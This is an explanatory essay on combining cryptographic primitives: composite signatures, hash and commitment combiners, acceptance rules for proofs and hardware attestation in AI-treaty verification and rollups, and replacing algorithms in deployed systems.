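The IESG acknowledges that many people asked for fewer than 18 combinations, but each one had somebody who wanted it. *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, from the web-delivery company Akamai, warns that two programs may both support composites and still have no combination in common. Key exchange avoided this problem because nearly everyone settled on X25519 with ML-KEM-768. Akamai also reports that the maintainers of several prominent implementations have no interest in composites, and that many people at the IETF doubt they are needed.

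Those doubts are reasonable for live connections but less so for documents that people will check decades later. The choice of second algorithm also matters more for documents, because neither RSA nor an elliptic curve would stop a forger with a large quantum computer. SLH-DSA, which NIST standardised alongside ML-DSA, would be a more durable choice because its security depends only on a hash function. Its signatures are large, and signing takes 14,000 times as much work as with ML-DSA-44, according to Cloudflare, but an office that signs a few reports a day could tolerate both.

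### The hash that both signatures share

The composite format has a weak point because both algorithms sign the same hash of the message. An attacker who finds two messages with the same hash doesn't have to break ML-DSA or RSA, since M' is the same for both messages and a composite signature on one is also valid for the other.

Something like this has already happened with a single signature. Flame, a spying program discovered in 2012, carried what looked like a valid Microsoft signature. Its makers had used a collision in MD5 to transfer a signature from a harmless certificate to one that let them sign software, without breaking RSA, the signature algorithm involved.

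Composites would be less exposed to hash collisions if their two algorithms didn't share a hash. ML-DSA hashes whatever it signs with a function from the SHA-3 family, while the usual forms of RSA and ECDSA use the older SHA-2 family. If each algorithm received the whole message, a collision would have to work in both families at once. The shared hash makes large files easier to sign, because the device that holds the keys needs only the hash, but it also gives the two algorithms a common cause of failure. This is an inference from the design, and nobody has a practical way to find collisions in the hash functions RFC 10073 uses. Still, a cautious signer could close the gap by signing two hashes of the message instead of one, which wouldn't make the signature longer.

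### Two hashes side by side

Two hash functions H1 and H2 can be combined by concatenating their outputs, giving H1(x) || H2(x). If two different files x and x' have the same combined hash, then H1(x) = H1(x') and H2(x) = H2(x'). A collision in the combined function is therefore a collision in both H1 and H2, so nobody can find one as long as nobody can find collisions in at least one of the two functions.

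This combiner protects against the failure of either function, but it adds little strength when both are sound. An attacker can find a collision in any 256-bit hash by hashing about 2^128 files and looking for a match, because 2^128 files form about 2^255 pairs. In 2004 Antoine Joux showed that the strength of two 256-bit hashes together can be as low as about 2^135. Cryptographers had assumed it was about 2^256, the number of files that the search described above would need for the combined 512-bit output.

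His attack works on *iterated* hash functions, which process a file one block at a time. SHA-256, for example, keeps a 256-bit internal state. It mixes the first 64-byte block into that state, then the second block, and so on, and the state after the last block is the hash. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Find two different first blocks that lead to the same state. This takes about 2^128 steps.
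2. From that state, find two different second blocks that again lead to a common state, for another 2^128 steps. The attacker now has four two-block files with the same hash, because either first block can go with either second block.
3. Repeat until there are 128 pairs of blocks. Choosing one block from each pair gives 2^128 different files, all with the same SHA-256 hash. The work so far is 128 × 2^128, or 2^135.
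4. Hash these files with H2. There are 2^128 of them, so there is a good chance that two also match under H2.

Each file is only 8 kilobytes long. Joux called a set of files that share a hash a *multicollision*. Building one takes surprisingly little computation, because doubling the number of files requires finding only one more collision.

H2 can be any function, because the attack uses it only in the last step. SHA3-256 has a much larger internal state (1,600 bits) that would make the first three steps impractical, but pairing it with SHA-256 doesn't help, because the attacker can build the multicollision in SHA-256. Getting the full strength of both functions would require two with large states, such as SHA3-256 and SHA-512/256. SHA-512/256 keeps a 512-bit state and shortens the result at the end.

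The pair is still safe, because an attack that takes 2^135 steps is far beyond any computer. It is also at least as strong as the better of its two functions. If SHA-256 collisions became easy to find, an attacker could build the multicollision quickly but would still need 2^128 steps to find a match in SHA3-256. Early versions of TLS used a weaker pair, signing an MD5 hash and a SHA-1 hash side by side. Joux's method reduces the strength of this 288-bit combination from the expected 2^144 to about 2^80, which SHA-1 was supposed to provide by itself.

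### Why the combined hash can't be short

A 64-byte hash is awkward in systems built for 32 bytes, so engineers have looked for a combiner with a shorter output. XORing the two hashes gives 32 bytes, but the result is insecure if one function is flawed in certain ways. In the extreme case, H2 is a copy of H1, and H1(x) XOR H2(x) is zero for every file. Keeping the first half of each hash also gives 32 bytes, but if either function fails, the other contributes only 128 bits, in which an attacker can find collisions with about 2^64 steps. Hashing the 64-byte string with a third function makes the security of the whole combination depend on that function.

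Dan Boneh and Xavier Boyen proved in 2006 that no combiner that calls each hash function once can have a shorter output than the two hashes side by side. Krzysztof Pietrzak extended the result in 2007 to combiners that call the functions any number of times, and found that their output can't be substantially shorter either. Both theorems concern *black-box* combiners, which use the hash functions without relying on their internal workings, and whose security proofs must turn any collision in the combined function into collisions in the originals.

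The security proof depends on the length of the combined output. Two 256-bit hashes have 2^512 possible pairs of values, so if the combined output is, for example, 400 bits long, many different pairs must produce the same output. Two files can then collide in the combined function even though their H1 values differ and their H2 values differ. Such files contain no collision in H1 or H2, so a proof that relies on extracting one fails.

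The theorems don't rule out a short combiner that exploits the inner workings of two particular functions or relies on some further assumption. But protection without such assumptions requires storing about 64 bytes.

Placing two hashes side by side also doesn't protect secrets, because the combined hash reveals everything that either function reveals. A hash function could resist collisions and still reveal part of every file, for example by copying that part into its output. This doesn't matter for a software update, because the file is public, but it is a serious problem for a commitment, which has to keep its contents secret.

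### The trade-off in commitments

A commitment has to be both binding and hiding. Suppose Alice has two commitment schemes and doesn't know which will fail. She can combine them in two simple ways, but each protects only one of these properties if a scheme fails.

A sender can commit to the same message m under two schemes and promise to open both commitments. To change m, she would have to cheat in both schemes, so the combination is binding if either scheme is binding. But if either scheme leaks its contents, m is exposed, so the combination is hiding only if both schemes are hiding.

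Alice can also split m into two shares. She picks a random string r as long as m, then commits to r under scheme 1 and to m XOR r under scheme 2. An eavesdropper who breaks the hiding of one scheme learns only one share, which is a random string, so m stays hidden if either scheme hides. But Alice can now cheat if either scheme stops binding, because changing one share changes the message. Suppose m is 1011 and r is 0110, so the other share is 1101. If scheme 1 no longer binds, she can open its share as 0010 instead, and the shares then combine to 1111.

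| What fails in one scheme | Same message under both | Two random shares |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | Still binding and hiding | No longer binding |
| Hiding | No longer hiding | Still binding and hiding |

Amir Herzberg analysed this trade-off in a 2005 paper on robust combiners. His version of the second method puts one commitment inside another instead of using shares. He proved that copying preserves binding and nesting preserves hiding, but that neither preserves both.

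### Commitments that hide unconditionally

Alice can avoid the trade-off if no attack can break the hiding property of either commitment scheme. She can then commit to the same message under both and needs a backup only for binding.

Some commitments *hide unconditionally*, meaning that they contain almost no information about the message, so even an attacker with unlimited computing power can learn almost nothing about it. Such commitments can't also bind unconditionally, because they must fit other messages as well as the true one. Alice is bound only because she can't find the openings for those other messages.

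Shai Halevi and Silvio Micali published a scheme of this kind in 1996 that needs only a collision-resistant hash function H. With a 256-bit hash, it could work like this:

1. Alice hashes her message, which gives a 256-bit string s = H(m).
2. She picks a random string x of 768 bits and computes y = H(x).
3. She picks a random table A of zeros and ones with 256 rows and 768 columns. Multiplying A by x, with the sums worked out by XOR, gives a 256-bit string Ax.
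4. She publishes y, A and b = s XOR Ax. To open the commitment, she reveals m and x.

The string b is the hash s of the message, masked by Ax. An eavesdropper who could work out Ax could recover s and test guesses at the message, but their only information about x is y. Since y is 256 bits long and x has 768 random bits, about 512 bits of x remain unknown, however badly H leaks. By a standard theorem, the *leftover hash lemma*, 256 bits extracted from them by a random table are almost perfectly random. For these lengths, even if H is insecure, somebody with unlimited computing power could tell two committed messages apart with an advantage of at most about 2^-128.

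Binding does depend on H. Suppose Alice can open the commitment to two different messages. If she reveals a different x each time, both values hash to y, which is a collision. If she reveals the same x, both messages must hash to the same s, which is also a collision.

Suppose Alice commits to the same m twice in this way, once with H1 and once with H2. To open the doubled commitment to a different message, she must find collisions in both functions, so it is binding if either one resists collisions. It hides m even if both functions are broken. This conclusion is an inference from Halevi and Micali's proof that hiding doesn't depend on the hash and Herzberg's proof that copying preserves binding.

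Each commitment needs its own x. If Alice used the same x and the same table in both commitments, the masks would be identical, and anyone could XOR the two b values to get H1(m) XOR H2(m). A rival with a list of likely messages could then test each one against that value.

### One of two, or two of three

Danny Harnik and colleagues showed in 2005 that a general one-of-two combiner for commitments also exists, even for schemes that don't hide unconditionally. Any secure commitment scheme can be used to build a *one-way function*, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and any one-way function can be used to build a commitment scheme. So Alice could take a one-way function from each of her schemes, run the two side by side on separate inputs, and build a new commitment scheme from the combined function. This doesn't contradict the trade-off, because it builds a new scheme instead of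 using the existing schemes' commitments as they are. The known general constructions are far too slow for practical use.

Schemes for *oblivious transfer*, in which a sender offers two messages and the receiver gets one of them without revealing which, are harder to combine. Harnik and colleagues proved that a broad and natural class of one-of-two combiners for it is impossible, but they found a combiner that works if two out of three schemes are secure.

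A third scheme also makes commitments easier. Herzberg combines his two methods, so that Alice can nest each possible pair of schemes (1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3) and commit to the same message with every pair. If one scheme fails, each pair still contains a sound scheme that hides the message, and one pair still has two sound schemes, which binds her to it.

Alice can do the same with three plain commitments and simple arithmetic. Suppose her message is the number 7. She picks a random step, such as 3, and commits to 10 under the first scheme, 13 under the second and 16 under the third. When she opens them, the verifier checks that the numbers are evenly spaced and subtracts the step from the first number to get 7. If the second scheme stops binding, she might change 13 to 14, but the verifier would reject 10, 14 and 16 because they aren't evenly spaced. If the second scheme stops hiding,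 an eavesdropper sees 13, which fits any message because the step is unknown. In practice she would do the arithmetic modulo a large prime, so that a single number reveals nothing about the message. This is ordinary secret sharing, and it tolerates one scheme that fails to bind and a different one that fails to hide.

For plain files, the doubled Halevi-Micali commitment is the better choice because it needs only one of its two hash functions to be sound. The two-of-three methods are useful when commitments must have a particular mathematical form, such as one required by a proof system, and an unconditionally hiding scheme isn't an option.

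### A training log under SHA-256 and SHA3-256

Suppose a state wants to commit today to a log of how it trained an AI model, so that a rival's inspectors can check the log later. If the state doesn't want to rely on one hash function, SHA-256 and SHA3-256 make a good pair because their designs have little in common.

In the simplest version, the state picks two random 32-byte strings, r1 and r2, and publishes SHA-256(r1 || log) and SHA3-256(r2 || log). The commitment is 64 bytes long, regardless of the log's size. To open it, the state hands over the log and both random strings, and the inspectors recompute both hashes from the same copy of the log.

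If somebody learns to find collisions in SHA-256, the state could prepare two logs that match under the first hash, but they would still differ under SHA3-256. The same holds with the functions reversed. With both functions intact, the state would need one collision in each, at about 2^128 steps apiece. (Joux's shortcut isn't needed here, because r1 and r2 are separate and the state can search for each collision independently.)

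Hiding is the weaker property of the 64-byte version, because the rival learns something about the log if either function's output reveals something about its input. The history of MD5 suggests that such a leak is much less likely than a collision attack. But the rival can keep the 64 bytes indefinitely, and the log may describe methods that the state wants to protect for decades.

The Halevi-Micali version removes that risk for a few hundred extra bytes. For each function, the state publishes y and b, at 32 bytes each, and the table A. A fully random table would take 24 kilobytes, but the proof also works if each diagonal repeats a single bit, which shrinks the table to 128 bytes. The state therefore publishes 192 bytes per function and 384 in total.

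| What fails | 64-byte version | 384-byte version |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions in one function | Binding and hiding | Binding and hiding |
| Collisions in both functions | Hiding only | Hiding only |
| One function leaks its input | Binding only | Binding and hiding |

The unconditional guarantee assumes that both 768-bit strings are truly random. Most computers instead collect a short seed, often 256 bits, from physical noise and stretch it with a hash function or a cipher. A string stretched from a 256-bit seed contains at most 256 bits of real randomness, however long it is, and y alone could be enough to identify it. Hiding would then depend on the generator, which may itself be built on SHA-256. A state that wants the unconditional guarantee has to take all 1,536 bits directly from a physical source that it trusts.

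## Combining proof systems and hardware attestation

A commitment stops a state from changing its training log later, but it doesn't show that the original log was true. The state could back the log with a zero-knowledge proof that the recorded training produced the model, or with attestations from the chips that did the work. Both kinds of evidence have failed in ways their designers didn't expect. A cautious verifier might therefore ask for several proofs or attestations, and would then need a rule for when to accept them.

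### Checking a computation without repeating it

A zero-knowledge proof shows a verifier that a particular program, run on particular data, gave a particular result, without revealing anything about the data beyond what the result reveals. In 2024 Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and colleagues proposed that AI developers publish commitments to their training data and their model, along with a proof that training on that data produced that model. An auditor could then check the training without seeing the data or the model's weights.

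The check has to take much less work than the computation. Language models spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers, and a verifier can check such a product with a method from the 1970s. Suppose the prover claims that tables A and B multiply to give C. The verifier picks a random list of numbers, r, multiplies B by r and then A by the result, and compares the answer with C times r. If each table has 4,096 rows and columns, computing C takes about 69 billion multiplications, and the check takes about 50 million.

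This works only if the prover can't predict r. Suppose a row of C should be (3, 5) and the prover writes (4, 4). If r is (1, 1), both rows give 8 and the error passes. If r is (1, 2), the true row gives 13 and the false one gives 12. A prover who knew that r would be (1, 1) could choose an error that would pass. Real proof systems use more elaborate checks and hide the tables behind commitments, but they also rely on unpredictable challenges.

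Provers usually want to produce one proof that anybody can check later, rather than wait for a challenge from each verifier. In the *Fiat-Shamir* method, the prover commits to the tables, hashes the commitments and uses the hash as the challenge. Changing any number in the tables also changes the challenge, so if the hash behaves like a random oracle, the prover can't choose an error that will pass the challenge.

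### What it costs to prove a model

Proving a computation takes far longer than running it. The proof-system company Polyhedra reported in 2025 that its zkPyTorch software needed about 150 seconds on one processor core to prove the computation behind each token (roughly a short word) produced by the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. At that rate, proving a 500-token answer would take about 21 hours, although many cores can share the work. *ZKTorch* (2025), by Bing-Jyue Chen, Lilia Tang and Daniel Kang, reports a proving time of a little over 20 minutes on 64 processor threads for one run of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model.

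Proving a whole training run is infeasible. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. At 150 seconds per token, proving just the computation of running the model on them would take about 70 million core-years, and training requires roughly three times as much arithmetic. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image classifier with ten million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

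A state could still prove a sample of the steps in a run. It would first commit to every step, and the inspectors would then pick at random which ones it had to prove. If 1% of the steps were false and the inspectors picked 500, the chance of missing all the false ones would be 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. If only a handful of steps were false, the inspectors would probably miss them.

Attestation takes much less computation than a proof, because the chip runs the program at close to normal speed and only has to sign a short statement. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that this kind of hardware separates the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it. Nvidia began shipping AI chips with this feature in 2023, according to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, and the largest cloud companies now sell it for AI work. Attestation could cover an entire training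 run, but the verifier has to trust the chip and its maker.

Neither method can reveal a training run that the state never declared.

### Three acceptance rules

Suppose a state supports one claim with three systems, such as two unrelated proof systems and an attestation. The verifier could require all three to pass, require two of the three, or accept the claim if any one passes.

Each system can be *unsound*, meaning somebody knows how to make it accept a false claim. It can also *fail*, meaning it produces no valid evidence even for a true claim, perhaps because it has a bug or its maker has gone out of business. The percentages below are illustrative and based on each system independently having a 5% chance of being unsound and a 10% chance of failing.

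| Rule | A false claim can pass if | A true claim stalls if | Chance of a false pass | Chance of a stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All must pass | All three are unsound | Any one fails | 0.01% | 27% |
| Any may pass | Any one is unsound | All three fail | 14% | 0.1% |
| Two of three must pass | Two are unsound | Two fail | 0.7% | 2.8% |

If all three systems must pass, one unsound system does no harm, but one failing system blocks verification. That makes it easy for a dishonest state to withhold evidence and blame a software fault. If any one system is enough, one failing system makes no difference, but a cheat needs to break only the weakest. Of these rules, only two of three tolerates one unsound system and, at the same time, a different one that fails.

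In general, if k of n systems must pass, the arrangement tolerates k − 1 unsound systems and n − k failing ones. These numbers add up to n − 1, so with only two systems the verifier can guard against one unsound system or one failing system, but not both. Once a break becomes public, the verifier will switch off the unsound system, which then counts as a failing one. Under a two-of-three rule, the other two must then both pass until a replacement is ready.

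No acceptance rule improves secrecy. Every proof concerns the same hidden model, and the verifier can study each one, even those not needed for acceptance. If a state hands over three proofs and one leaks the weights, the other two can't undo the leak. Every proof system the state uses must therefore keep the secret for as long as it matters, because the verifier can store the proofs and wait for a break. Some proof systems hide unconditionally, as the Halevi-Micali commitment does, which removes this risk. Others were never meant to hide anything. Cryptography Engineering's *How to Prove False Statements* (2025) points out that blockchain developers sometimes call a system "ZK", for zero-knowledge, when it only verifies computations.

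### Late breaks in proof systems

In January 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov published an attack on Fiat-Shamir proofs. Cryptographers had known for years that the Fiat-Shamir method could fail for protocols designed to make it fail. The new attack worked on a standard protocol based on GKR, which checks a program layer by layer.

They chose to prove a statement about a program that contains a copy of the hash function. As it runs, the program can compute the challenge in advance and adjust its own numbers so that a false result passes, much as a prover who knew r could write (4, 4) above. The attack works with any hash function. They also showed that, for any program, they could write another that always computes the same results but for which they could "prove" any false result. An inspector would therefore have to examine how a program is written as well as what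 it computes.

In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Schneier found the result exciting as theory but expected no practical attacks, because the programs involved are still highly contrived. That is reassuring when the verifier or a neutral party writes the program, but in an AI agreement the prover might write its own training code, which would give it the freedom required for the attack. This risk is an inference, since the attack did not involve a neural network, but zkPyTorch does use a proof system from the GKR family.

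One defence is to choose a hash function too complicated for the program to compute. This is awkward for systems that use *recursion*, in which one proof checks other proofs, because their programs must compute the hash to do the checking. A treaty could instead fix the exact program before anyone knows which claims it will be used to prove.

A different assumption failed that November. Many proof systems use only hash functions, which makes them attractive against quantum computers. The prover expands its record of the computation into a longer, redundant one, so that any cheating spreads errors widely, and the verifier checks a random sample of entries. The more errors a cheat must leave, the fewer entries the verifier needs to check. If the redundant record is twice as long as the original, cryptographers can prove that a cheat survives each check with a probability of at most about 0.71,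 but they conjectured that the true figure was close to 0.5. With 128 checks, a cheat's chance of success would be about 2^-128 under the conjecture, but the proven limit is only about 2^-64. Designers often relied on the conjecture because it halved the number of checks and kept proofs short.

Crites and Stewart (2025), in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*, disproved several versions of the proximity gaps conjecture that support the security of widely used systems, including FRI, STIR and WHIR. Fenzi and Sanso (2025), in *Small-field hash-based SNARGs are less sound than conjectured*, found a related security shortfall in proofs that calculate with small numbers to save time. Mohnblatt (2025), in *Proximity Gaps*, recalls that many commentators called the refutations a huge blow. The podcast Zero Knowledge describes the effect as a slight loss of conjectured security. This milder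 view fits better, because the conjecture failed near its extreme limit and the proven security bounds still hold.

Designers could respond by changing parameters, without replacing the whole system. In December 2025 the Ethereum Foundation (2025), which supports the Ethereum blockchain, asked teams building proof systems for it to reach 100 bits of proven security by the end of May 2026 and 128 bits by the end of that year. It also asked them to document their recursion, which is how they join proofs together, because each team does this differently. In the example above, reaching 128 proven bits would take about 256 checks and make the proof longer.

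Ordinary programming mistakes have done more direct damage. In March 2026 the security company OtterSec (2026) described how it had broken the soundness of six proof systems. The systems broke the rule that a prover must put every value that affects the check into the hash before computing the challenge. If the software leaves a value out, the prover can choose it after seeing the challenge. Requiring proofs from two of those six systems would not have stopped somebody who knew about both flaws. Two codebases are weaker protection than they appear, because separate teams can make the same mistake.

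### Late breaks in secure hardware

In 2025 researchers published three physical attacks on the hardware that servers use for attestation. WireTap and Battering RAM affected an older generation of machines. TEE.fail, disclosed in October, worked on the latest systems from Intel and AMD. According to SecurityWeek, it also broke the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips, which relies on the Intel and AMD processors.

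The attacks removed the assurance that a signed statement describes what a machine ran. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the TEE.fail researchers forged an attestation for software with nonsensical fingerprints, and that the forgery passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. Someone able to do this could run a forbidden training job and present a valid signature for a permitted one.

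Neither manufacturer planned a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) explains that such physical attacks had always been outside the protection Intel offers, and The Hacker News (2025) reports that AMD took the same position. There was no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside a laboratory. The researchers suggested software protections, which would probably be expensive, but an update can't repair the memory encryption, so a lasting fix would require new chips.

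The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a well-guarded data centre, but not for an agreement between rival states, where the prover owns the building and has years alone with the machines. Moving the chips to the verifier's territory would make it harder for the prover to forge attestations, but the verifier could then try to extract the model. Unmitigated Risk's timeline includes one such attack, HyperTheft, which recovered model weights from protected hardware in 2024.

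The same timeline lists breaks in every year from 2023 to 2025. In one cryptographic break, Google found in February 2025 that AMD used an insecure hash function to check updates to the processor's internal code, so an attacker could install a malicious update. Given that record, a verifier should expect at least one serious break in attestation during a multi-year agreement. A proof system built on different mathematics would still protect the claims it covers, but those may be only a small sample of the run because proofs take so much computation.

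### Taiko's two proofs and its council

*Rollups* already combine these kinds of evidence. A rollup is a service that processes blockchain transactions outside Ethereum and reports the results back, so that Ethereum can release money to the right people. A false report that passes the check can empty the account that holds users' deposits.

In 2025 Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, proposed a two-of-three design. Ethereum would accept a result at once if a mathematical proof and a hardware attestation agreed on it. If only one supported the result, anyone could dispute it during a challenge period, and the outcome would determine whether Ethereum accepted it. A human council could replace faulty parts, immediately for the hardware checks and after a 30-day delay for the others.

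Taiko, a rollup with a related design, requires exactly two of four possible pieces of evidence, according to L2BEAT's *Taiko Alethia*. Two of the four are attestations from Intel's SGX hardware, which runs two different versions of Ethereum's software. The other two are proofs from the systems SP1 and RISC Zero. Since 3 August 2026, at least one of the two pieces submitted has had to be a proof, so an attacker who breaks the hardware still has to defeat a proof system. If RISC Zero stops working, SP1 and an attestation are enough. If both proof systems stop working, Taiko stops too, because it doesn't accept two attestations.

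It adopted that requirement six weeks after an attacker stole about $1.7 million on 22 June 2026. The attacker registered a dishonest machine as a trusted one and got Ethereum to accept a false result. BlockSec's *~$4.1M Lost* (2026) attributes the theft to two errors that were harmful only in combination. Intel's hardware worked as designed, but someone had mistakenly published a signing key for Taiko's software, and the program that checked attestations left out a necessary test.

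The August change suggests that two attestations had been enough before. An OpenZeppelin audit lists a version of Taiko's checking program that accepts any two pieces of evidence, which is consistent with this reading but doesn't prove that Taiko was using that version. If it was, the two pieces relied on the same chips and the same faulty check, so one failure defeated both. Requiring two of four pieces of evidence would then have given little more protection than requiring one.

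Taiko stopped producing blocks and at first urged users to withdraw their money, according to The Block's *Ethereum Layer 2 Taiko halts block production following exploit*. L2BEAT's records show no transaction data from Taiko for almost eight days. A blockchain can survive such a pause, but a state might worry more about eight days without evidence about a rival's data centres than a bank would about a theft of this size.

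Four of the five members of Taiko's council can replace the acceptance rule immediately, and users can't veto the change. The council doesn't vote on individual results. Until September 2026 it had nine members and needed seven approvals for an emergency change. Smaller groups control the programs that check the proofs. For SP1, two of three keyholders can add or freeze a checking program. A council makes fast repairs possible, but the soundness of the arrangement then depends on its members, and rival states would have trouble agreeing on who they should be.

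In late May 2026, Base, a rollup run by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, introduced a stricter form of "any may pass". Either a proof or an attestation is enough, but a result with only one must wait longer before users can rely on it. When both agree, withdrawals can settle within a day. A proof overrules an attestation, and if one system supports two contradictory results, Base automatically disables it. The two systems aren't fully independent. Base uses SP1 for its ordinary proofs and either SP1 or RISC Zero to prove that its attestations come from genuine hardware, so a flaw in SP1 might weaken both.

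The waiting period protects Base because its transactions are public, so anyone can recompute a result and dispute a false one. Rival inspectors couldn't recompute a secret training run because they wouldn't have the data. They would also probably never see two contradictory results, since only the prover would submit any. Waiting longer would therefore do little to make "any may pass" safe for an AI agreement, unless the inspectors had some other way to check the claim.

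## Replacing an algorithm in a running system

Taiko's council can change an acceptance rule for all its users at once because they all rely on the same program on the same blockchain. Most systems can't be changed for everyone at once. A bank's customers connect through thousands of combinations of browsers, phones and payment terminals, and the bank can't force any of them to update. Replacing an algorithm in such a system takes years, and both the old and new algorithms have to work in the meantime.

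*Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's main advice on replacing an algorithm in a running system. In the IETF's advice, *Guidelines for Cryptographic Algorithm Agility and Selecting Mandatory-to-Implement Algorithms* (RFC 7696), Housley (2015) concedes that past attempts at agility haven't fully succeeded, largely because people are slow to switch off the old algorithms.

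### From inventory to removal

A hospital group that wants to replace RSA has to begin with an inventory, because RSA may be in its website, its staff's login cards, its scanners and some billing software that nobody has looked at for years. Barker and colleagues advise starting with the most valuable data and automating the search. Good tools for this seem to be scarce. NIST circulated a draft of the guide in Chen (2025), *The second draft of NIST cybersecurity white paper 39*, and the first person to reply asked which tools could compile an inventory. Another suggested CycloneDX, a standard format for listing the cryptography inside a product, and knew of no alternative except homemade ones. In October 2026 US government auditors found that federal agencies still hadn't fully identified their vulnerable systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring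 RSA* (2026).

The hospital's messages also need identifiers, labels that show which algorithm the sender used. TLS, for example, uses the number 4588 for X25519 with ML-KEM-768. Without labels, every change of algorithm requires a new version of the whole protocol. A label can identify a single algorithm or a complete *suite*. With four key exchanges, three signature schemes and five ciphers, labelling each algorithm separately takes 12 numbers, and labelling every possible suite takes 60. With suites, programmers don't have to work out which combinations are safe, but the number of suites grows quickly as algorithms are added.

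Next comes the new code. Replacement is easier if each program asks a shared library to "sign this" instead of containing its own RSA code, because the library can then switch to ML-DSA without any change to the program. This works only if the program makes no assumptions about size. An ML-DSA-44 signature is about six times as long as an RSA signature of comparable strength, so a database field designed for RSA will cut it off. The library can also enforce a policy. Barker and colleagues give the example of one that refuses to encrypt anything new with Triple DES, an old cipher, but still decrypts files from the archive. (Old signatures are harder to deal with than old files, because someone may have learned to forge them.)

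When two machines communicate during the transition, they have to negotiate which algorithm to use. Each side lists what it supports, and they pick the best option they share. The hospital can now use ML-DSA with some partners, but it has to keep RSA until it can tell that the rest are ready. Email software can list the algorithms it accepts, so a sender can tell when every recipient supports the new one. Internet providers, who sign statements about which network owns which addresses, can't negotiate because everyone has to check the same signatures. They plan to introduce a second signature algorithm everywhere before phasing out the first. Systems can use a hybrid of the old and new algorithms during the transition.

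At some point the hospital has to refuse the old algorithm. Everybody can do this on the same date, called a *flag day*, or each organisation can choose its own. Either way somebody loses their connection, so administrators put it off. Browsers kept supporting the weak cipher RC4 until an engineer, Andrei Popov, led a campaign against it. Certificates make the delay worse because the authorities that vouch for websites have their own certificates, which often last for decades. A browser that rejects the signature algorithm on one of these also rejects every certificate issued under it.

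Once systems refuse the old algorithm, developers can delete its code. Housley recommends measuring which algorithms people use and removing the rest, since code that rarely runs can contain bugs that nobody notices.

### How Logjam forced a weaker algorithm

Attackers can exploit the delay between adding a new algorithm and refusing the old one. In the 1990s, US export rules limited the strength of encryption in software sold abroad, so TLS's predecessor included deliberately weak "export" modes. The government relaxed the rules in 2000, but many servers still accepted those modes in 2015, when researchers announced Logjam, an attack that exploited them.

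Logjam targeted Diffie-Hellman key exchange, in which the server sends a large prime number along with its public value g^y. The export mode used 512-bit primes. An attacker positioned between a browser and a server proceeded as follows:

1. The browser offers ordinary Diffie-Hellman. The attacker replaces the offer with one that lists only the export mode.
2. The server sends back a 512-bit prime and g^y, and signs them. Its signature covers these numbers and some random values from both sides, but not the name of the mode.
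3. The attacker relabels the reply as ordinary Diffie-Hellman and passes it on. The browser finds a valid signature and accepts the short prime.
4. The attacker works out y and derives the connection's keys. Both sides finish by exchanging checksums of the whole conversation, which should reveal the tampering, but the checksums depend on those same keys, so the attacker can forge them.

Working out y is fast because most of the computation depends only on the prime and can be done in advance. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues spent a week preparing for one prime and could then find any secret based on it in about a minute. Because 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same prime, that week of computation made it possible to attack about 7% of the million most popular secure websites.

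Users were exposed even if their browser maker had removed the export mode years earlier, because the server still accepted it and the browser didn't check the length of the prime. As long as either side accepts weak parameters, supporting a better algorithm gives no protection against someone who can interfere with the choice of algorithm. Bhargavan concluded in a later talk that obsolete cryptography "can bite you decades later".

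TLS 1.3 closes this gap because the server signs a transcript that includes the browser's original offer. An attacker who changes the offer has to forge that signature, even after breaking the key exchange. TLS 1.3 also drops the export modes and allows only a short list of approved primes, the smallest of which is 2,048 bits long.

An attacker might instead try to push both sides back to TLS 1.2. To prevent this, a server that supports TLS 1.3 but negotiates an older version puts a fixed eight-byte marker in its random value. In older versions, the server does sign that value when it uses Diffie-Hellman, so the attacker can't remove the marker, and a modern browser disconnects when it detects it.

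The same protection stops an attacker from deleting the ML-KEM share to force a connection onto X25519 alone, unless the attacker can forge the server's signature while the connection is being set up. Barker and colleagues warn that if the algorithm protecting the negotiation is weaker than the algorithms being negotiated, a flaw in it lets an attacker influence all the other choices. Authentication also can't help if the best algorithm both sides support is weak.

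### Menus and fixed suites

Some engineers concluded from attacks like Logjam that protocols shouldn't negotiate algorithms at all. WireGuard, Jason Donenfeld's program for private networks, has one key exchange, one cipher and one hash function. Users have no algorithms to configure, and an attacker can't force them onto a weaker one. The original Linux version had fewer than 4,000 lines of code, few enough for one person to review. If one of the algorithms breaks, Donenfeld expects everyone to install a new version.

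Housley accepts much of the case against long lists of algorithms. Deployed algorithms are hard to remove, and even a skilled administrator may struggle to choose well from a long list. Some governments lengthen the list by legally requiring their own algorithms, which can force manufacturers to make incompatible products for different countries. But he thinks the simplicity of a single suite misleads designers, because every algorithm ages. His example is WEP, the only encryption method in the first Wi-Fi standard. The designers had built many details of the protocol around it. When WEP proved weak, replacing it took a very large effort, made harder by the need to keep older equipment working.

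Housley considers a version number the minimum, but it protects a fixed suite from downgrades during a transition only if everybody switches at the same moment. A defender of fixed suites could argue that WireGuard avoids the mistake WEP's designers made and that a clean design needs only a version number. Replacing the whole protocol, however, just moves the choice from algorithms to versions. While both versions are in use, machines still have to choose between them, and an attacker can interfere with that choice. The POODLE attack did this in 2014 to browsers that retried failed connections with older and older versions of the protocol. By making enough attempts fail, an attacker could force them down to SSL 3.0, from 1996.

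A company with 200 laptops can do that over a weekend, so a fixed suite works well there. That isn't possible on the web, because no single organisation controls both ends of its connections. WireGuard does allow one change. Users can mix an additional secret key into its key exchange, which uses the same curve as X25519. Rosenpass adds its quantum-resistant keys this way.

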